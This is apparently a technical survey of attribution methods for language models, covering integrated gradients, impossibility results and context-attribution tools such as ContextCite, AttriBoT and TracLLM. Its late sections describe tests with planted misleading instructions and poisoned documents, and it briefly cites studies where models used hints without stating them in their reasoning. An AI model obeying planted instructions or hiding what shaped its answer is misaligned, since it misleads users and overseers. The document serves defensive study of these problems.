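Plain gradients can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A model's output can be similarly flat when the model is almost certain of its answer.

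Their alternative, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. Write e for the numbers in the input's embeddings, b for the corresponding baseline numbers and F for the output's score. The attribution to number i is

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(e − b)) / ∂eᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. In the small function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change. In general, the attributions satisfy an identity called *completeness*:

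Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(e) − F(b)

A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the total, and used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline in which every embedding is zero. The paper's reason is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit for a word that doesn't matter. But no actual word has that embedding, and most points on the path from the baseline to the prompt don't match any word either. This raises much the same objection as deleting words, which is that the model is run on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

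Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs. This result is limited because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can also treat interchangeable inputs equally and give a different answer. For example, suppose the function is the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), and the inputs go from 0 to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number throughout, while the Shapley value gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

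A method's mathematical properties also do not reliably predict how well it works in practice. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* passes the output's score backward through the model and divides it among the inputs to each layer. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised it because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. But *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that it beat plain gradients, which do not have this flaw, on 60 model failures. Masking the tokens that relevance propagation ranked highest changed the wrong prediction in every case, after about 1.7 tokens, compared with 96.7% of cases and 3.7 tokens for gradients. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients.

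### What the impossibility theorem rules out

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and *linear* cannot reliably support such predictions. A method is linear if, whenever a model's output is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

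The problem appears even in a model with one input. Suppose the output is 0.1 at a baseline input of 0 and 0.6 at the actual input of 1. Completeness requires the score to be 0.5, the difference between the two outputs. The output might rise early and be flat around 1, or it might stay at 0.1 for most of the way and be climbing steeply at 1. The score is 0.5 in both cases, although a small change to the actual input would have no effect on the output in the first case and a large effect in the second.

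Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs. For any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution score, they construct a model that has both. The construction requires a baseline outside the range of changes in question and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

Now suppose someone uses the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Let *specificity* be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

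specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. So a score of zero does not show that a model ignores an input, and a positive score does not show that increasing the input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

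The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five collections of tabular data and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The researchers did not test language models, so how large the problem is for prompts is still unknown.

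Despite the theorem, these methods work for linear models, and plain gradients reliably predict the effects of sufficiently small changes. Complete scores are also still a valid way to divide the difference in output between the actual input and the baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions about some other change.

One can also always change the input and run the model again. For a model with ten numerical inputs and a limit on how steeply its output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a given sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The archivist's problem is much easier. The archivist can change the visitor's suggestion to 1935 and compare the probabilities to see whether the assistant still favours 1931.

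### Averaging over the missing word

A researcher can treat the word as unknown and average over everything it might have been, instead of choosing one replacement. Kim and colleagues did this for models that classify text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for generated text that uses only the model's own probabilities.

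Write x₋ᵢ for the prompt with the token at position i unknown. The position is still there, but any token in the vocabulary could fill it. The score of the actual token is

A(i) = ln [ p(y | x) / p(y | x₋ᵢ) ]

The model supplies the numerator directly. The denominator is an average over every possible token w:

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(y | x with w at position i) × p(w | x₋ᵢ)

The last factor is the probability of w given the words on both sides of it. A language model that reads from left to right does not supply this, because it predicts w from the earlier words only. Bayes' rule fills the gap:

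p(w | x₋ᵢ) = p(w | earlier words) × p(later words | earlier words, w) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the same product over all tokens in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Everything on the right is now a next-token probability or a product of them.

For example, suppose the visitor asks "When did the old bridge open for the first time?" and the answer is "1931". To score "open", we assume that only three words in the vocabulary could fill its position. The numbers are invented.

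| Word | Probability after "When did the old bridge" | Probability of "for the first time?" after it | Product | Weight | Probability of "1931" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| close | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| reopen | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.020, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The average probability of the answer is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.485. The score of "open" is therefore ln(0.60/0.485) = 0.21 nats.

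That score is surprisingly low for a word that determines what the question is about. Replacing it with "close" would lower the answer's log-probability by ln(0.60/0.02) = 3.4 nats. The averaged score is low because the rest of the question makes "open" easy to guess. If the visitor had asked only "When did the old bridge open?", and the question mark were equally probable after each of the three words, the weights would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the same answer probabilities, the score would rise to 0.65 nats.

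The average always includes the actual word, so the score cannot exceed −ln p(actual word | x₋ᵢ). For "open" in the longer question, this limit is −ln 0.80, or 0.22 nats. This is the overlap problem from the previous section, occurring within a single prompt.

Scores can also be negative, which means that the alternatives would have made the response more probable on average. In one test, a small Llama model split "Passage" into two tokens, and the second, "age", got a negative score. The response was a muddle of quotation marks and remarks about grammar. In the calculation, the model favoured "entence", as in "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the response began with "The answer is 1997", which was correct.

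A direct calculation needs one model run for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is two million runs, compared with 20 for deleting each token once. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable tokens, but leave this to future work. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities for words in the prompt, which chatbots and commercial interfaces may not provide.

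Shilpika and colleagues applied the score to eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using seven prompts, one of which had a false premise ("What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?"). They compared the score with five other methods on only six of the models because their software did not support the other two. The software also failed to run one of the five methods on Llama. They report that their score was usually better than the other methods or close to them.

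These tests show that the calculation works on small models and can lead to a useful change in a prompt. Seven prompts are too few to establish which method is best, particularly for much larger models. One of the four measures replaced the top-ranked tokens and recorded how far the response's probability fell, which may favor a score that is itself based on replacing tokens. Other measures have different biases. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that keep each token with a probability set by its score. In these tests, a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the input and can look more faithful for that reason alone.

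Shilpika and colleagues also infer from the scores that the older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, had learned the distribution of their training text less well than the newer models had. That is plausible, but the older and newer models also differ in design and training data, so the scores alone do not establish it.

### When outputs become inputs

Before the assistant produces "1931", it may already have written "The bridge opened in". Those words are part of the output and also input for the next token. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a score has no fixed meaning until the analyst decides how to treat these earlier words.

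Nguyen's *Attribution Contract* specifies five things, whose initials in the paper's notation spell SCOPE: the model score, what the analyst holds fixed (the conditioning), the output to explain, the generation process and the features eligible for credit. In the paper's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". There are at least two reasonable ways to explain "noir":

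| Part of the contract | Which words helped predict "noir"? | Which words of the prompt account for "noir"? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" |
| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" |
| Process | One token after another | One token after another |
| Eligible features | The prompt and "Le chien est" | The prompt only |

Holding "Le chien est" fixed means leaving it in the input without scoring it. Most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" under the contract in the middle column and to "black" under the contract in the right column. An analyst could also explain the whole French sentence at once by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

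Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for treating the first result as an answer to the second question. The archivist would commit this fallacy by seeing that most of the credit went to "The bridge opened in" and concluding that neither the visitor's hint nor the documents mattered. The town might then adjust how the model generates text when it should have corrected a document.

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a model's answers, each up to 16 tokens long, to 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive attribution, the model's own words received 29% of the total, ignoring signs. The question received 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to template tokens, such as the markers that divide a chat into turns, and much of that went to the marker that opens the text. Excluding the generated words also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens,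 and on average only 56% of the top five stayed the same. The exact percentages apply to short answers from one model, but the generated words' share is too large to ignore.

The choice of score also affects how prompt tokens are ranked. Nguyen compared the token's probability, its log-probability and its *logit*, the raw number from which the model calculates the probability. The resulting rankings had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings. A probability and its logarithm can give different rankings, even though they always rise and fall together, because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path and the two scores give different weight to different parts of it.

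#### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

The 120-question experiment used a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. As Integrated Gradients moves the input along the path from the baseline, the router can abruptly switch to different blocks. The output then jumps, but the gradient does not include the jump, so the attributions no longer add up to the total change in output.

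Nguyen measured the discrepancy on 60 questions. The median discrepancy was 121% of the total change with 50 steps along the path and 47% with 200. Forcing the router to keep the blocks it had chosen for the actual input reduced these figures to 37% and 17%, respectively. Switching between blocks therefore explains much, but not all, of the discrepancy.

Nguyen also tested a *masked-diffusion* model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In one version, the discrepancy fell from 97% with one step to 18% with 256. Another version reached 13%, but only after 2,048 steps. According to Nguyen, the decline is steadier because this model's order of filling the blanks stays fixed during the calculation. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the router, because the two models differ in many other ways.

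*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that gradient-based scores can still pick out relevant facts in diffusion models. On logic puzzles that the model solved, the scores credited the right answer to facts in the correct chain of reasoning far more often than chance would predict.

The ranking can still be useful when the discrepancy is large. In the mixture-of-experts model, removing tokens in the order given by Integrated Gradients lowered the score faster than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested. Across those tokens, the size of the discrepancy was only weakly related to the quality of the ranking. Nguyen observes that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to incomplete methods. That does not make those methods more reliable.

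### Passing influence through generated text

Holding the generated words fixed avoids the self-attribution fallacy, but it ignores how the prompt affected those words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with CAGE, a method that traces influence from the prompt through the intermediate text.

CAGE starts with any method that scores how much earlier tokens or sentences affect a later one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

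Suppose a visitor writes: "The bridge opened in 1934. The tunnel opened eight years later. When did the tunnel open?" The assistant first writes "1934 plus 8 is 1942" and then gives the answer, "The tunnel opened in 1942". To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the question itself, and suppose the influences are as follows:

| Influence on | Bridge sentence | Tunnel sentence | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
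| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The tunnel sentence's direct score is three times the bridge sentence's, but 80% of the influence on the answer comes through the calculation, which depended on both sentences. CAGE gives the bridge sentence 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.53 and the tunnel sentence 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.47.

For longer texts, Walker and Ewetz put the direct influences in a matrix A, with one row for each token or sentence and zeros in the rows for the prompt. The total influence is

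Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. The first term contains direct influences, A² contains paths with one intermediate stop, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five scoring methods and tested it on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured *coverage*, the fraction of the relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by up to 134%. The gains were largest for the methods that replace or remove sentences, and small or absent in several tests with gradients.

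However, coverage is a flawed measure. A method that gives every sentence the same score gets perfect coverage if a problem has no more irrelevant sentences than relevant ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from CAGE spreading credit more evenly.

The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, which covered arithmetic, questions that require several facts, and repeating facts from a list. Average improvements ranged from 11% to 16%.

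Because CAGE discards negative scores, it cannot identify a sentence that made the answer less probable. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and skipped the rescaling, the values grew uncontrollably and their signs flipped from one step to the next. CAGE also multiplies the influences along a path, which only roughly approximates what happens inside the model.

### Outputs that follow long reasoning

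Many models write pages of reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning already contains the conclusion 1931, the final "1931" may depend almost entirely on that text. Deleting the visitor's hint but keeping the reasoning would then barely change the answer's probability, even if 1931 appeared in the reasoning only because of the hint. The archivist should find the year's first appearance in the reasoning and attribute that token to the words of the prompt. Another option is to score the reasoning and the answer together.

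*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores a chosen set of prompt words together. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with those words masked, keeping the response the same, and then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the words. For each operation in the model, it uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the slope at the original input. The scores add up to the measured difference, and they can be negative. When two quantities change together, the method splits their joint effect equally, which is only a convention.

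In deletion tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeltaTrace did better than six other methods on 10 of 13 tasks, with the largest gains on mathematics and questions that require several facts. DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace, another method designed for long responses, on all three tasks where the model must look up several items at once.

Other methods examine the reasoning step by step. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove one sentence or step at a time and record the change in the log-probability of every later step. Each run scores all the later steps at once, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In tests on four reasoning models, their method predicted the effects of removing steps better than an earlier masking method, and much better than asking a model which steps mattered.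 *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the sum over paths for models that process both images and text, where part of an image can affect the answer through a written description of it.

All these scores explain one particular response. If the visitor had left out the hint, the model might have written different reasoning and still reached 1931. Testing that requires generating many new responses without the hint, which takes much more computation than scoring an existing one.

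The written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which models used hints without mentioning them, or invented elaborate justifications for wrong answers that the hints suggested. If the visitor's "1931" affected the answer without appearing in the reasoning, a method that only follows the written steps could miss it. The direct link from the prompt to the answer therefore needs its own score, even when the reasoning seems to explain the answer fully.

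## Scoring the passages supplied as context

Three retrieved documents have only eight subsets, so the archivist could run the model on each subset and see which ones produce the answer 1931. An encyclopedia article can contain a hundred sentences, which have far too many subsets to test. Even deleting the sentences one at a time takes about a hundred runs. Methods for *context attribution*, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues named the problem, differ mainly in how they reduce the number of runs or the compute each run takes.

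### ContextCite

Their own method, ContextCite, approximates the model's behaviour with a formula simple enough to read off. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into *sources*. These are usually sentences, but they can be words, paragraphs or whole documents.
2. Toss a coin for each source, and delete the sources that lose. Every subset is then equally probable.
3. Run the model on what remains and record p, the probability of the original response. The model does not write a new one.
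4. Convert p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of scores can take any value, and so can a logit.
5. Repeat this 32 to 256 times, and fit a linear formula to the results:

logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it was deleted. The weight wᵢ is the source's score.

The fitting procedure is LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This *sparsity* lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was roughly the sum of the effects of deleting each alone, as a linear formula assumes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting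 it changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two, and found that most statements had few relevant sentences.

To attribute one statement in a longer answer, the researcher keeps the earlier part of the answer in place and records only the probability of the statement's tokens. Each run gives the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so the same 32 runs can be used to attribute every sentence.

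### Where the linear fit fails

Suppose the context has three sentences. Sentence A is "Opened 1931", B is "The bridge opened in 1931", and C is "The bridge is built of granite". The answer "1931" has a probability of 0.90 if A, B or both are present, and 0.10 if neither is. C makes no difference. The two logits are 2.2 and −2.2, and an ordinary linear fit to all eight subsets gives

logit(p) ≈ −1.1 + 2.2 v_A + 2.2 v_B + 0 v_C

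| Sentences present, with or without C | Actual probability | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The fit gives both copies a high score because each weight is the average effect of adding a sentence across all combinations of the others, including those without the other copy. Leave-one-out would give each copy a score of zero. But the weight of 2.2 does not accurately predict the effect of deleting A from the full context. The formula predicts that this deletion would lower the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, but the probability actually stays at 0.90.

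If the model instead needed both A and B to answer 1931, the weights would again be 2.2 each, and only the constant b would change, from −1.1 to −3.3. The scores are therefore the same whether A and B are two copies or two halves of an argument, and so are Shapley values. Three more runs, one without A, one without B and one without either, show which is the case.

The fit fails completely when effects cancel. Suppose A now gives the year as 1931, B gives it as 1934, and the response is "The documents do not settle the date". That response has a probability of 0.90 with both sentences, because they conflict, and 0.90 with neither, because no date is given. With only one of them, the model gives that sentence's year, so the probability of the response is 0.10. Adding A therefore raises the logit by 4.4 when B is present and lowers it by 4.4 when B is absent, and both weights are zero. Leave-one-out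 is more useful here because it shows that deleting either sentence would change the answer.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, 2026) lists such effects among those that linear formulas miss, and replaces the linear formula with one that can represent interactions between pairs. This improved the choice of worked examples for a prompt, among other tasks, by 40%. The work mainly attributes behaviour to training tasks, so it is only indirect evidence for retrieved passages.

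Redundant passages are common enough to affect attribution. Yuan and colleagues searched long documents for every statement of the facts each question required. They found an exact copy outside the location listed in the benchmark for 19.5% of the questions, and for 54% of those about financial reports. Two human reviewers checked 30 questions, confirming all 15 labelled as having a copy and finding missed copies in two of the 15 labelled as having none, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. Yuan and colleagues also confirmed that an ablation-based method splits the credit among copies. They propose finding the copies first and masking them as a set. Masking automatically detected copies achieved 78% of the additional effect of masking every copy listed in the annotation.

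### Two standard tests

The *top-k log-probability drop* measures how much less probable the response becomes when the k highest-scoring sources are deleted:

top-k drop = ln p(y | x, c) − ln p(y | x, c without the top k sources)

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. In the first example above, the top-1 drop is zero whichever copy ranks first, and the top-2 drop is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 nats.

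The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, tests the scores of all the sources together. A researcher deletes random subsets of the sources, records the probability of the response each time, and adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded probabilities, where 1 means they put the subsets in the same order. In the first example, the linear weights have an LDS of 0.82 across the eight subsets, even though the formula gets every probability wrong. In the example of the conflicting dates, leave-one-out scores have an LDS of 0, although they correctly predict the effect of each single deletion. The LDS mostly tests contexts with about half the sources missing, which are very different from the context the model had.

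Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on answers and summaries by two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. The attention scores came close to ContextCite for Llama but did badly for Phi-3.

Part of ContextCite's advantage comes from its similarity to the tests. It fits a sum of weights to the results of random deletions, and the LDS measures how well a sum of scores predicts those results. Similarly, no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out ranks sources by exactly that quantity. A method that replaced each sentence with a placeholder could estimate the effect of that replacement perfectly and still score lower than a method that deletes sentences. These tests can show that a method estimates the effects of deletion badly, but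 using them assumes that deletion is the right comparison.

Other tests use passages that people have labelled as relevant, or text that the researchers planted. Labelling doesn't depend on deleting passages, but it only shows which passages support an answer, and the model may have used another passage with the same information, or none. For example, if the model can produce the fact without the passages, every passage may correctly get a score near zero. Planted text is a clearer test because the researchers can check that the response changed when they added it.

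### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Exact leave-one-out takes one run with the full context and one with each source removed. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) presents several ways to estimate the same scores with less computation.

The first saving involves no approximation. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fiftieth sentence does not affect its calculations for the first 49. Storing and reusing those calculations halves the work in theory, and made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice.

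AttriBoT can also delete whole paragraphs first, keep only the highest-scoring ones, and then delete sentences within those. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The two would differ if a paragraph stated the same fact in two sentences, because deleting either sentence would have no effect while deleting the whole paragraph would have a large one. The high correlation suggests that such repetition was rare in HotpotQA, but it may be more common in a financial report.

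Using a smaller model to score the sources reduces computation the most. The large model writes the response, and a small model from the same family calculates how deleting sources changes that response's probability. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. For more accuracy, the small model can discard the least promising sources and the large model can score the rest.

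Together these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that attributing a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by how well the fast scores identified the sources with unusually high exact scores, and AttriBoT did better than ContextCite with much less computation. That comparison favours AttriBoT because ContextCite was not designed to estimate leave-one-out effects. When two passages repeat a fact, exact leave-one-out misses both, and so will a fast approximation.

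The number of runs need not grow with the length of the context at all. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, treat each passage as having a dial that turns it off gradually, by masking the model's attention to it. They then use calculus to predict what happens when one dial goes all the way:

- A single backward pass gives the first-order effect of every dial exactly.
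- Random combinations of dials give estimates of the higher-order effects, for all passages at once.
- The algorithm runs the model separately for the few passages whose estimates look least certain.

For an error of ε, the required number of calls is proportional to √ln(1/ε) / ε, regardless of the number of passages. The proof assumes *stability*, meaning that higher-order effects shrink quickly and do not grow with the context. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm limited to the same kinds of query can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

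That constant factor is large. With the values used in the proof, an error of 1/16 on the paper's normalised scale and a 99% chance of success would take roughly 19,500 calls, each needing more compute than an ordinary run. Deleting passages one at a time takes less compute for any context with fewer than 19,500 pieces. Far fewer calls may be enough in practice. Liaw and colleagues used eight calls per trial in an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model with 12 short passages. The estimates were accurate, and the higher-order effects shrank as the proof requires. They describe the test as a proof of concept and note that exact deletion may be faster with so few passages.

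### Searching and sampling more cleverly

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few passages that matter instead of scoring every passage separately. Suppose the context has 200 passages and the archivist asks for the top five. TracLLM divides them into eight groups of 25, scores each group, and keeps the best five. It then splits each of these in half, scores the ten new groups, and keeps the best five again. It repeats this until five single passages remain, after six rounds of scoring in total.

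TracLLM can score the groups with any existing method, and its main version uses Shapley values estimated from random orders. If two passages produce the answer only together, whichever is added first contributes zero, and these zeros lower both passages' averages. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest contributions, for instance the top 20%. Wang and colleagues prove that a search based on Shapley values finds every responsible passage if the output appears only when all of them are present, or if any one of them is enough to produce it. The proof requires the archivist to ask for at least as many passages as are responsible, and real outputs may fit neither case.

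For their tests, they planted a misleading instruction five times in documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words and divided the documents into 100-word passages. The table gives the results for one of the three collections. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages with planted text that the method returned.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per document |
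|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 72% | 60% | 411 |
| Shapley values, five random orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192 |

Leave-one-out did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after each deletion. Giving the model one passage at a time and recording the probability of the response (second row) worked as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. On all the other collections, this one-passage method came within three percentage points of TracLLM. The tests were ideal for it because a single planted passage could usually produce the output by itself. It would fail if the answer followed only from two passages together. TracLLM is designed to handle that case, but these results provide little evidence of how much better it does.

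Random subsets are also wasteful because many of them contain nothing relevant. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm, CAMAB, that uses the results so far to choose each subset. A multi-armed bandit problem is like that of a gambler deciding which slot machine ("one-armed bandit") to try next. CAMAB keeps an estimate of each passage's weight, along with its uncertainty. In each round it draws a plausible value for every weight, includes the passages whose values are positive, runs the model and updates the estimates. It therefore includes passages that seem useful often, while still trying uncertain ones.

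CAMAB needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods to reach the same quality. With 40 runs on HotpotQA, its top-1 drop was 0.52 nats per token, compared with 0.48 for SHAP and 0.43 for ContextCite. SHAP caught up as the number of runs grew, and at 100 runs it had the larger top-3 and top-5 drops. CAMAB had stopped improving at around 60. CAMAB is therefore most useful for someone who pays for each call to a commercial model, provided the service returns token probabilities.

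Pan and colleagues suggest that their algorithm also captures interactions, because it stores a matrix of relationships between passages. In one example, the matrix linked two passages on the same subject. But the matrix directly records only which passages the algorithm tested together. The final scores are still weights in a linear formula, so the problems with redundant and conflicting passages remain.

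### Scores without new deletions

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens, which helps when one sentence contains several facts. It builds a nearest-neighbour predictor, like the one described earlier, from the context. To explain "1931" in a response, it finds the positions in the context whose preceding words are most similar to those before "1931", and checks whether the tokens that followed them were also "1931". Exact Shapley values normally require exponentially many evaluations, but an efficient formula exists for nearest-neighbour predictors. Once the context has been encoded, TokenShapley needs no further runs of the language model.

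On a dataset where people had marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley picked the right passage 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 76% to 84% for a method that compares the model's internal states. However, its scores are exact for the nearest-neighbour predictor that stands in for the language model, not necessarily for the model itself. If the model worked out a date by adding eight to 1934, the context would contain no matching token to credit.

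Whether TokenShapley beats ContextCite also depends on the test. When Xiao and colleagues compared five selected sentences with labelled answers in Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley narrowly beat ContextCite, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.417 against 0.412. On news summaries, where they measured the log-probability drop, ContextCite with 64 runs scored higher, with 1.38 against 1.01 for one model and 1.48 against 1.33 for another. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to ContextCite directly optimising that measure.

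Attention weights are another cheap source of information. When a model produces a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from it. Averaging these weights over all heads gives unreliable scores, because many heads attend to text that has no bearing on the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how far to trust each head:

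score of source s = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to s)

AT2 finds the coefficients θₕ by deleting random parts of many training examples and choosing the values that best predict the effects. This training needs 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run, and the results are about as good as those of a ContextCite-style fit with many deletions. ContextCite at 32 runs per response would use as much computation as the training after about 2,000 responses. A developer would have to repeat the training for each new model and would need access to the model's attention weights. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task at hand.

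AT2 takes little enough compute to use while the model is answering. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asking the question again improved the answers more than selecting passages with 32 deletions did.

The next table estimates the cost of explaining one response with 200 passages in its context.

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 201 |
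| AttriBoT, with groups of ten | 42, half of them on a tenth of the text |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 |
| Shapley values, five random orders | about 1,000 |
| TracLLM, top five, five random orders | about 290, on ever shorter inputs |
| CAMAB | 20 to 60 |
| TokenShapley | none after encoding the context |
| AT2 | less than one, after 64,000 for training |

*MaxShapley* (2025), which is harder to place in this table, proposes a way for search engines to share credit among websites whose content overlaps. It breaks the answer into key points and asks a language model how well each source supports each point, so ten sources and six points take 60 calls. A point's value is the highest support score any source gets for it. If one source supports a point at 0.9 and another at 0.6, their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3. This handles overlap well, but the scores measure support, so a website could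 earn credit for a point that the model took from elsewhere.

### Finding planted instructions

A web page can contain text written to manipulate any model that reads it. If the manipulation succeeds, the planted text has changed the response, so a contributive method should give it a high score. In tests with two kinds of planted instruction, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. For false documents planted in a question-answering database, 78% to 89% of the passages TracLLM returned were planted. Asking the model to cite its own sources worked much worse for the planted instructions, with precision of 21% to 25%.

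The same search can also find text that misleads a model unintentionally. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its sources included a joke comment on Reddit. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM can identify such comments.

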